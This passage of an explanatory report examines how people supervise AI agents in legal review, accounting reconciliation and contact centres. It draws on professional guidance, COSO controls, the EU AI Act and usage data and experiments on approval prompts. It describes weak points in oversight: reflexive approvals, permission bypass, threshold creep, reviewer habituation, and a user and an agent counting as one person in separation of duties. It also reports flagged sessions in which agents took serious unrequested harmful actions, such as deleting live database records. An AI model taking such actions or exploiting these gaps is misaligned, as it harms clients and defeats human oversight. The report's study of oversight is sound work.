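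California's guidance is less definite about how much checking is enough. It requires lawyers to review and approve "all outputs" but does not specify what reviewing a table of 1,800 cells involves. Read strictly, it could require someone to open the source behind every cell, while a looser reading would let a lawyer check a sample of cells, read every clause that affects the price, and approve the rest. The looser reading is more practical, but a lawyer who adopts it has no agreed sample size to cite if a missed clause later costs the client money. An article in the National Law Review criticises recent guidance from the American Bar Association and Mississippi as incomplete, imprecise or incorrect, although it does not dispute general principles such as protecting confidentiality and verifying outputs.

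Bar associations also have to decide whom or what a lawyer must supervise when using an AI agent. Oregon's opinion covers agents that handle client intake, the first conversations with people who may become clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), it applies the rule on supervising nonlawyer assistants, but to the company that provides the agent rather than to the agent itself. California relies on the duty of competence, stating in a footnote that it requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". In both states, responsibility stays with the lawyer rather than passing to the software.

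Managing lawyers in California must set policies on AI and train their staff, including paralegals and others without a law licence. A junior lawyer must not use an agent improperly, even if a senior lawyer tells them to. These duties matter for non-technical staff more broadly, because a paralegal may do most of the checking while a lawyer is responsible for it. The lawyer then needs to know what the paralegal opened and read, which a "Verified" mark does not show.

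Opposing lawyers may become another check on AI errors. Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes a proposed opinion on lawyers who discover that an opponent failed to review and correct AI output. The opinion considers whether a lawyer must identify misstatements in the opponent's filing and inform the court, and when to report the opponent for discipline. Such duties could catch errors in litigation, where an adversary reads every page, but no adversary reads the buyer's contract table.

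Fees affect how carefully people check AI output. California lets lawyers charge for the time they spend reviewing it, and suggests flat fees for predictable assignments. The client pays for a thorough review under an hourly fee, but under a flat fee each extra hour of checking reduces the firm's profit. A firm that charges flat fees might therefore set a minimum amount of checking in advance.

Errors in a review table are easy to correct until the client acts on it. Once the client has signed the purchase in reliance on the table, a supplier can exercise a termination right that the review missed. A court filing is harder to undo than an unused table but easier than a signed purchase. The lawyer can correct it, but the judge has already read it, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist.

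### Finance work: reconciling accounts

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money, such as a bank statement and the company's ledger, and explaining every difference. Accountants do much of it at the month-end close, when they finalise the books for the period. COSO describes an agent that gathers balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and compiles a package for a person to review.

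COSO gives an example of how to divide decisions between an agent and staff. The agent may enter a match in the ledger if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes into a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. The threshold has to be validated because a model can give a confidence score of 95 percent and be right much less often. The company therefore first has to check the model's scores against cases where staff know the answer.

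The threshold determines how many items a person reviews. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 bank transactions, posts 9,600 and queues 400 for review. With two days left before the books close, a manager might lower the threshold to cut the queue to 150. The agent would then post the other 250 without review, even though they are no more certain than before. COSO calls this "threshold creep". Under its example controls, several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to check that they are still accurate.

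The log serves both auditors and the accountants working through the queue. For areas of significant impact, COSO recommends recording the prompts, outputs, model version, settings and add-ons, so that an auditor can reconstruct events months later. The accountants need a shorter record, and COSO suggests attaching the reason for any override to the transaction, where the next person to open it will find it.

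COSO is not a regulator, and KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's authoritative frameworks from supporting guidance such as its publication on generative AI. Companies that already use COSO's 2013 control framework still have good reason to follow the guidance, because it maps each recommendation to that framework's principles. Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, advises companies to match the level of human review and approval to the risk of each use and to how much decisions depend on the AI's output.

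An error in this work can be a missing entry. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI system used past invoices to record accruals, which are costs a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system failed to record the monthly accrual. There was no doubtful match to queue for review. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's spending with what they expected, a check that predates AI. Closing the books took longer, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month.

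False alarms can also cause delays. In another example, a wrong currency setting made an agent reject many valid matches between sister companies, which delayed the close by two days. Every rejected match was visible, so staff were at least working on the right problem during that time. The company now checks the exchange rates automatically each morning.

### What counts as checking the agent's work

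Accountants distinguish between relying on an AI system's output and checking it independently, a distinction most office software doesn't make. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. For example, the company is relying on an agent if the agent matches ledger entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the matches by looking only at the agent's output. It is not relying on the agent if a person repeats the matching, on all the items or a sample, and records the result.

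An employee who opens the agent's summary of the 400 invoices, sees 400 green ticks and clicks "Approve" has relied on the agent completely. To avoid that, the employee would have to match some of the original invoices to their purchase orders without the agent's help. COSO expects more evidence where a company relies on AI, including a record of the prompt and model version, the reasons for choosing a sample and how staff resolved exceptions.

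One weakness of the distinction is that redoing even a small sample counts as not relying on the agent. An employee who rechecks 40 of the 400 invoices could easily miss all eight bad matches. COSO allows the company to keep proportionately less evidence in that case, even though the other 360 matches rest on the agent's work alone. The employee might reasonably check all the large payments and sample the rest.

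COSO lists other ways to test an agent, such as running it on cases with known answers, comparing its output with that of an independent model or a fixed calculation, watching for unusual patterns, or commissioning an outside review. Human review can range from redoing everything to sampling the exceptions. In the invoice job, sampling only the exceptions would miss the thirty invoices the agent paired by value, because it recorded them as ordinary matches. COSO also recommends periodically redoing reconciliations by hand, which would give staff some of the practice that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

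An accountant can reverse most ledger errors by posting a correcting entry, which leaves both entries visible. A payment is much harder to recover, so a company could sensibly let an agent post internal entries by itself but require a person to release money. A rise in reversed entries is a useful warning, and COSO suggests tracking it.

### Whether an agent and its user count as two people

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it. For example, the person who prepares a payment does not approve it, and the person who adds a supplier to the records does not pay that supplier. A thief therefore needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

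When an employee approves work prepared by their own agent, the record can look as if two people were involved. The log for the invoice job might read "prepared by agent, approved by employee", which is enough to complete a form with one box for the preparer and one for the approver. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to review or approve its output, though it does not directly address whether an agent counts as a separate preparer. In the invoice job, the employee writes the instructions, connects the folder and sets the permissions, so by COSO's principle somebody else should approve the file.

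For the purpose of preventing fraud, an agent and its user count as one person. An employee could put a false invoice in the folder, tell the agent to accept invoices under €5,000 without a purchase order, and approve the result, all without an accomplice. The agent might object, but a company cannot rely on that.

The arrangement does help somewhat with honest errors. An employee who reviews the agent's matches, rather than their own, may notice a wrong account number. But an employee who defined "match" too loosely in the agent's instructions may apply the same definition when checking. A colleague who knows the suppliers and did not write the instructions is more likely to ask why an invoice has no order number. That colleague needs to see the invoices themselves, because approving the work from the agent's summary alone adds little protection.

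COSO supports comparing the output of independent models, which can expose a mistake that only one of them made. But an employee who configures both agents still controls the preparation and the check, so adding a second agent doesn't separate those duties by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* leaves consequential decisions with the user, but it is for the employer to decide whether the user may make them alone. A charity with one bookkeeper still needs a trustee or manager to approve payments after it buys an agent, though small organisations will be the most tempted to count the agent as a colleague.

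Agents that assign work can also accidentally break the separation of duties, and COSO lists routing rules that do this as a key risk. If the usual approver is on holiday, an agent looking for another qualified approver might send a payment file back to the person who prepared it. In one of COSO's examples, an agent sent audit papers to a junior employee because a field describing staff expertise was wrong. The company then required a second check before any high-risk papers were assigned. COSO also advises testing new routing rules in a simulation. Recording the expected routes would help staff spot deviations.

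### Operations work: supervising many agents at once

A lawyer or accountant usually supervises a batch of work that can wait, but in a contact centre dozens of AI agents may be talking to customers at the same time. If an airline uses agents to rebook flights and issue refunds, one might refund the wrong customer or promise something the airline's policy does not allow. The airline may be able to recover the money, but the customer will already have read the promise.

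Cresta, which makes software for contact centres, sells a supervisor's screen called the Agent Operations Center. A grid at the top shows up to 100 live conversations, coloured by how urgently each needs intervention. The supervisor can open a conversation to see a short summary of what is happening and what the agent needs.

When an agent is uncertain or encounters a risk, it asks for help, which Cresta calls "raising a hand". The supervisor can then send the agent guidance that the customer doesn't see, write to the customer directly, pause the agent or transfer the conversation to a human employee. In a difficult case, the supervisor can stop the agent, take over for several exchanges and then hand the conversation back. Unlike the permission prompts in general office software, these controls let the supervisor fix the work as well as allow or deny an action.

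Cresta chose terms such as "raising a hand" and "whispering" so that supervisors would manage agents much as they manage people. Some of those habits carry over, such as checking in and giving feedback, but others may mislead supervisors. An experienced supervisor can often hear when a new employee is struggling, but an agent may state a false refund policy as fluently as a true one. Unless the agent or the monitoring software detects the problem, the conversation's colour on the grid will not warn the supervisor.

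Supervisors also need time to answer agents' requests for help. Suppose 100 conversations are under way at once and each lasts ten minutes, for a total of 600 an hour. If agents ask for help in one conversation out of twenty, supervisors receive 30 requests an hour. At three minutes each, these take 90 minutes to answer, so one supervisor would fall behind. Two could keep up, but they would have little time to review anything the agents did not raise.

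Cresta's designers compare the problem to matching passengers with drivers in a ride-hailing service. The software has to route requests to supervisors with the right skills and enough time. It also has to handle supervisors who accept a request but don't respond, problems that return after being marked as resolved, and periods when no supervisor is online. If no one is online, the request may go to the contact centre's ordinary queue. A manager choosing such software should ask what the agent does while it waits, because some customers, such as one with a flight in an hour, can't wait until morning.

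Too many alerts can lead staff to ignore them. COSO lists this alert fatigue among the risks of AI monitoring, along with settings that drift until they catch too little. It recommends that when staff silence an alert, they set a date for the silence to expire. Otherwise, a silencing rule added during a busy week could hide the same problem for years.

Live supervision therefore needs to be followed by a review of finished conversations. COSO recommends that people review a sample of transactions against criteria suited to the work, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. The choice of sample matters more than the review form. If the airline reviews only conversations in which an agent requested help, it will miss those in which an agent made a mistake without requesting it. It should sample uneventful conversations at random and include extra conversations with large refunds. Someone should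 then compare the refund with the booking and the policy, since the amount can be wrong even when the transcript is polite and well written.

### The administrator's view and the employee's view

Many dashboards for agents are designed for administrators. Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025 as a place for IT departments to register and control an organisation's agents. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, announced in May 2025, has a similar purpose. In June 2025, Salesforce added a Command Center to its Agentforce software to track measures such as error rates and how often agents escalate to a person. Cresta's grid involves supervisors more directly in the work, because they can open a conversation and change its outcome.

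An administrator needs to know which agents exist, what they can access and who is responsible for them. COSO's sample inventory entry for an invoice tool names the accounts payable team as owner and lists the tool's purpose, data, model and importance. With an inventory of such entries, an administrator can find an agent that nobody approved or whose owner has left the company. The inventory does not show whether a particular invoice was matched to the right order.

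The employee responsible for the work needs to see the invoice, the order and the agent's reason for matching them. A screen that shows only that the agent is running normally and has used its tools as permitted gives the employee information meant for an administrator. Other employees can see a problem but lack the authority to fix it. For example, a service manager may be able to see that an agent keeps misreading the refund policy but have no permission to change its instructions. COSO says an owner should have both the authority to make changes and accountability for the results. Nobody signs each case in operations work, so this kind of ownership is the closest equivalent to a signature.

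### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build measures into the product, identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place, or do both.

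The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

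The last item requires more than a stop button. If a finance agent stops halfway through its work, the company needs to know which entries were posted. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 adds a rule much like separation of duties for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. Both must be "natural persons", so an agent and its user could not count as two.

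Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the provision on automation bias in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect a duty to make people aware of the bias to be hard to enforce. Context matters in the contact centre, for example, where a supervisor who receives 90 minutes' worth of requests every hour may be fully aware of automation bias and still accept whatever the agent proposes.

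Most of the work described above falls outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, interpret the high-risk category. Commission pages such as *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services* give examples for each field.

| Field | Uses the Commission treats as high-risk | Uses it places outside the listed category |
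|---|---|---|
| Law | Drafting judgments for a judge | Transcribing court hearings |
| Finance | Scoring a consumer's creditworthiness for a loan | Monitoring credit exposure after a loan; assessing companies' claims for reimbursement |
| Operations | Assigning shifts according to workers' performance; ranking emergency calls by urgency | Tracking parcels and alerting the employee in charge |

Reviewing contracts for a client, matching supplier invoices and reconciling a bank account do not resemble any of the high-risk uses. A lawyer acting as an arbitrator might come under the rules, because the category for courts also covers alternative dispute resolution. A firm's use of AI to manage its own staff can also be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores a law firm's associates on billing, speed and responsiveness to emails, then uses the score to allocate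 clients' matters.

Having a person approve the result does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch explains that, under the draft guidelines, human oversight cannot exempt a system because the Act already requires it of high-risk systems. There are exceptions for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines call for a narrow reading of these exceptions.

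Article 14 does not yet apply to these uses. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, and the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply to the uses in the table from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

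One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). Providers who follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Until there is one for human oversight, they have to work out for themselves what an effective review screen looks like.

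## Usage records: how people supervise agents in practice

AI companies log which tasks people hand to agents, how often they approve an action and when they stop one. These logs cover far more real work than any researcher could watch, but the companies that keep them also sell the agents. The most detailed figures come from Codex and Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. Anthropic's figures for Cowork cover what people delegate but not how they supervise it.

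### Who delegates, and what they hand over

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI said that more than 5 million people used Codex each week. About 20 percent were not developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), a report published the same day, counts 20 percent as knowledge workers and at least another 5 percent as personal users. By either count, roughly three quarters or more of users were developers.

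The total has since grown several times over. Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By 30 September they had more than 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Office staff probably make up a larger share than in June, because OpenAI built ChatGPT Work for them, but the share can't be calculated from the combined figures.

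It is also hard to tell who counts as a developer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), by a team of OpenAI staff and academics, used a model to label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal use, then gave each user their most common label over 30 days. In a small test on employees, the labels fitted more than 90 percent of engineers and of sales staff. But an accountant who spent the month having Codex write scripts to compare ledgers could count as a developer. OpenAI reports that 46 percent of knowledge workers on Codex use it to write code in a given week, so many of them may be accepting code they cannot read.

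Data from employers that supplied job titles show that people in the same profession use agents unevenly. Johnston and colleagues measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. In organisations outside OpenAI, the average legal user got 1.9 percent of their output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT, but Codex produced 17.6 percent of legal users' combined output. A few legal users were evidently delegating a great deal while most had barely started, so figures for the whole group mainly reflect the heavy users.

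Adoption can also happen quickly. Among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff, Codex's share of output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20 percent in early April, then to about 75 percent within a month. The company was running training sessions at the time. Few employers have as much in-house expertise, and staff elsewhere who changed as fast would have only weeks to learn how agents fail.

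People are also delegating bigger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of the individual users in the sample sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users therefore tend to delegate their largest tasks before they have seen much of how the agent understands the job, which makes the opening instructions especially important.

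Estimates conflict on how many people supervise several agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, based on an advance look at OpenAI's June report, reported that over 60 percent of users ran more than one Codex task at the same time at some point in the day. The published report puts the share at roughly 50 percent. Johnston and colleagues found that about a third of users outside OpenAI did so at any point during a week, counting only tasks in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds. A longer period should produce a higher figure, so the definitions or the groups of users must differ. Johnston and colleagues give the clearest definition, and by their count most people supervise one agent at a time.

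By contrast, only about 11 percent of OpenAI's own staff kept to one agent at a time that week, and nearly 29 percent had five or more running at some point. Axios also reports complaints of mental fatigue from people who run several agents at once.

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes work closer to the invoice job. An automated system sorted 1.2 million sessions into 20 kinds of work. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026.

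| Kind of work | Share of sampled Cowork sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and infrastructure | 7% |
| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |

The largest category includes reconciling spreadsheets, combining scattered updates into one report and building checklists for new employees. The invoice job would probably belong there, since Anthropic had no separate category for finance. The categories are based on the task rather than the user's occupation, so a lawyer who has Cowork format a filing may not appear under legal work. Anthropic also capped how many sessions it sampled per hour, so the sample underrepresents busy hours.

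Anthropic calls about half of this use "the work around the work", meaning the status reports, slide decks and trackers that many jobs require but few people consider their main responsibility. An error in a status report usually does less harm than one in a payment file. But professional rules seldom require anyone to review a status report, and its author may have delegated it because they didn't want to spend time on it.

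### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents divide the work in Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and classed each as planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude.

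On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per message from a person. It still took about eight when people made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and took about sixteen when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

This division of labour looks sensible, but a count of decisions gives each one the same weight. In the invoice job, the agent's choice to pair thirty invoices by value could look like a detail of execution. The employee might have made most of the planning decisions and still missed the one that put the payments at risk.

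In about 70 percent of sessions, the model could also infer the person's occupation from signals such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as evidence that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer building a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer.

The model separately rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale, for the task at hand only. It based this rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python can still rate as an expert by specifying the exact reconciliation rules for a Python script and catching the unusual case it gets wrong.

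Occupation made little difference to the results. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34 percent of the time, and everyone else 29 percent. Expertise in the task mattered more. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or above. Anthropic adjusted these rates to compare similar work of similar value in the same month. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the rest.

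Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing how to program, which gives experienced accountants an advantage over junior clerks. Most of the benefit came with basic competence, so a clerk may not need many years of experience to catch up. People outside software who choose to work in Claude Code are probably more confident with computers than their colleagues, so the gap between occupations might be wider if an employer gave the tool to everyone.

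### Why a transcript cannot verify the work

A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and found at least one firm sign of it in the transcript. The signs included tests that passed, changes saved to the project's history and the person's own statement that the work was good. Nobody independently checked the finished work.

Suppose the finance employee receives the payment file, sees 400 completed lines and types "Perfect, thank you." A model reading that conversation would have a clear goal, a finished file and a satisfied user to go on, and no more evidence of the eight wrong matches than the employee had. Because there are no tests to run on a payment file, the employee's thanks might be the only available sign of success.

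Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, slightly above software engineers, but Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

The method could also distort the comparison between novices and experts in either direction. An employee who knows the suppliers may spot a wrong match and complain, which adds evidence of failure to the transcript, while a novice may accept the same file and thank the agent. That would make expertise look less useful than it is. But the model rated expertise and success from the same conversation, so it may have rated users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly, which would exaggerate the benefit of expertise.

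Anthropic compared some labels with automatic logs. According to the logs, code had changed in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the model can identify what kind of work took place, but not that the code was correct. Anthropic also says it cannot see whether people later used the work or threw it away.

### How supervision changes with experience

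Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a person's message until Claude stops working, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

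Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned where to direct their attention, and requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without making the work safer.

Another possible explanation is that people get tired of approving actions and stop paying attention. The rise in interruptions is some evidence against this, because people who have stopped watching are unlikely to step in. This evidence is limited, though, since interruptions could also rise for other reasons. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. They would then interrupt more even if they objected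 no more often than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

People interrupt for other reasons too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the person already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced group is also unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who found Claude unreliable may have left long before reaching 750 sessions, leaving a group with more reason to trust it.

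Both readings may be partly right, even for the same person. An experienced user might quickly notice that the agent has opened the wrong folder but miss a wrong account number. Researchers would need to check the work from uninterrupted turns to find out which errors people miss.

Anthropic cautions that trust in agents may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where work can be harder to check than code. An accountant watching an agent run scripts may also not know when to interrupt. If so, accountants could turn off approval prompts as programmers do without developing the programmers' habit of interrupting.

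Claude's questions might help non-technical staff more. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 35 percent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An accountant can answer a question about partial deliveries more easily than understand a script. However, the agent has to recognise when to ask, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

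Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built, about half of them for software engineering. A model classified 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67 percent on the most complex. It sometimes mislabeled calls with no involvement as having some, so the true figures are probably lower. Customers appear to supervise the most complex tasks least closely, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

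Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, but that figure doesn't measure how much each call matters. If the invoice agent could send the payment file to the bank itself, that one irreversible call would be the most important of the 1,200.

### Approving prompts, plans and whole classes of actions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

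People may approve most prompts out of habit, or because they are careful users with a reliable agent. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a person who refused only that one would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A high approval rate therefore can't show whether people read the prompts. That requires a test with a known right answer, such as the dangerous command that Anthropic had researchers plant among the prompts of 1,053 paid testers.

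The figure for plans is more informative because a person who rejects a plan has usually read enough of it to object. Some rejections are probably just requests to change a single step, and others may reflect poor plans, so 39 percent does not measure how many errors people caught. Even so, it suggests that people consider a plan before deciding on it, whereas they often respond to a prompt just to continue.

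This figure is an argument for having non-technical staff approve plans, since an accountant can judge a matching rule more easily than a command. But it comes from people reading plans for code, and office staff might accept a plausible plan more readily if they have never seen one go wrong.

The 97 percent also leaves out every action that users had already exempted from prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command. Another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so these rules are nearly as broad in practice. 62 percent had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

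Permission rules are dangerous when they cover more than the person had in mind. A programmer who lets an agent run Python should know how much that permits, but an office worker who clicks "Always allow" to get past a prompt about one harmless email may not realise that the rule also lets the agent email the payroll to someone else.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated action review, using real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting records from a company's live database.

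Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions with automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. In the following invented example, the percentages match Anthropic's, but more sessions end in serious harm under automated review.

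| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

This could happen if, for example, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. The safety systems would then flag many sessions in which the automated review had worked and nothing bad had happened. Blocks are fairly common. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included one.

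People also choose which mode to use. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes do serious damage. Manual approval would then look worse than it is, even if people reviewed carefully.

The comparison does show that serious harm gets past human approval in real work. Finding out whether automated review would reduce it requires either the rate of harm across all sessions or an experiment that randomly assigns sessions to human approval or automated review. Harm is also flagged only if it is visible in the session, so in office work a payment file with a wrong account number would probably never be flagged.

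### Whether reviewers become less careful

Removing prompts can leave people with more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that business customers' staff who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually checks before they go into the main version. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review pull requests written by AI agents.

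The study used public records from about seven months of 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposals from agents. It divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages, from earliest to latest. A reviewer could approve a proposal, request changes or only comment.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
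|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest stayed the same.

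The rise in approvals of agents' code is unlikely to reflect greater leniency towards everybody, because approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects, and 728 of the reviewers had also reviewed agents' code. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8 percent for human-written code and 30.7 percent for agents' code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. The comparison uses monthly totals, however, and does not follow each reviewer over time.

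The extra approvals may have been deserved, since the agents received updates during 2025 and better code should pass more often. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers' experience predicted approval, while the calendar date added little. But each person's later reviews also happened on later dates, so the two are hard to separate. The researchers also found that the proposals were not getting shorter, though length doesn't reliably show how hard a change is to check.

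Yu and colleagues rely mainly on the comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting just as closely. The reviewers whose approvals rose also commented less, which Yu and colleagues consider more consistent with habituation. However, reviewers usually comment on a line because they have found a problem with it, so a careful reviewer would leave fewer comments on better code. The decline in comments therefore does not by itself show that reviewers were reading less.

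The median time between a proposal's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because most of that time could be spent in the queue. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog, which would give reviewers a reason to hurry.

The study is therefore good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience reviewing it, but only suggestive evidence that they check it less carefully. Finance staff might change faster than these programmers because they see the same suppliers every month and have no automated tests to flag errors. They might also change more slowly, because the harm from a wrong payment is more obvious than the harm from a flaw in a shared software project.

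Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, and showing people their approval rates alongside the defects found later. A finance team could find those defects by having a colleague recheck a random sample of approved invoices against the original orders each month. A rise in approvals would be justified if the colleague also found fewer errors, but if errors did not fall, the team would know that its reviewers were letting more of them through.

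## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Experimenters can test how carefully people approve an agent's actions by deciding in advance which requests a person should refuse, then counting the refusals. Three such experiments appeared between August and November 2026. One used paid testers working on code, another recruited only people outside the software industry, and the third used volunteers from social media.

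### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to answer permission prompts from a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

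The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated action review blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the automated review allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, so on this task the human check added about half a percentage point to the share of commands blocked.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated review's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain this decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who click through quickly, that would explain some of the decline. Anthropic does not say how it chose when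 each command appeared.

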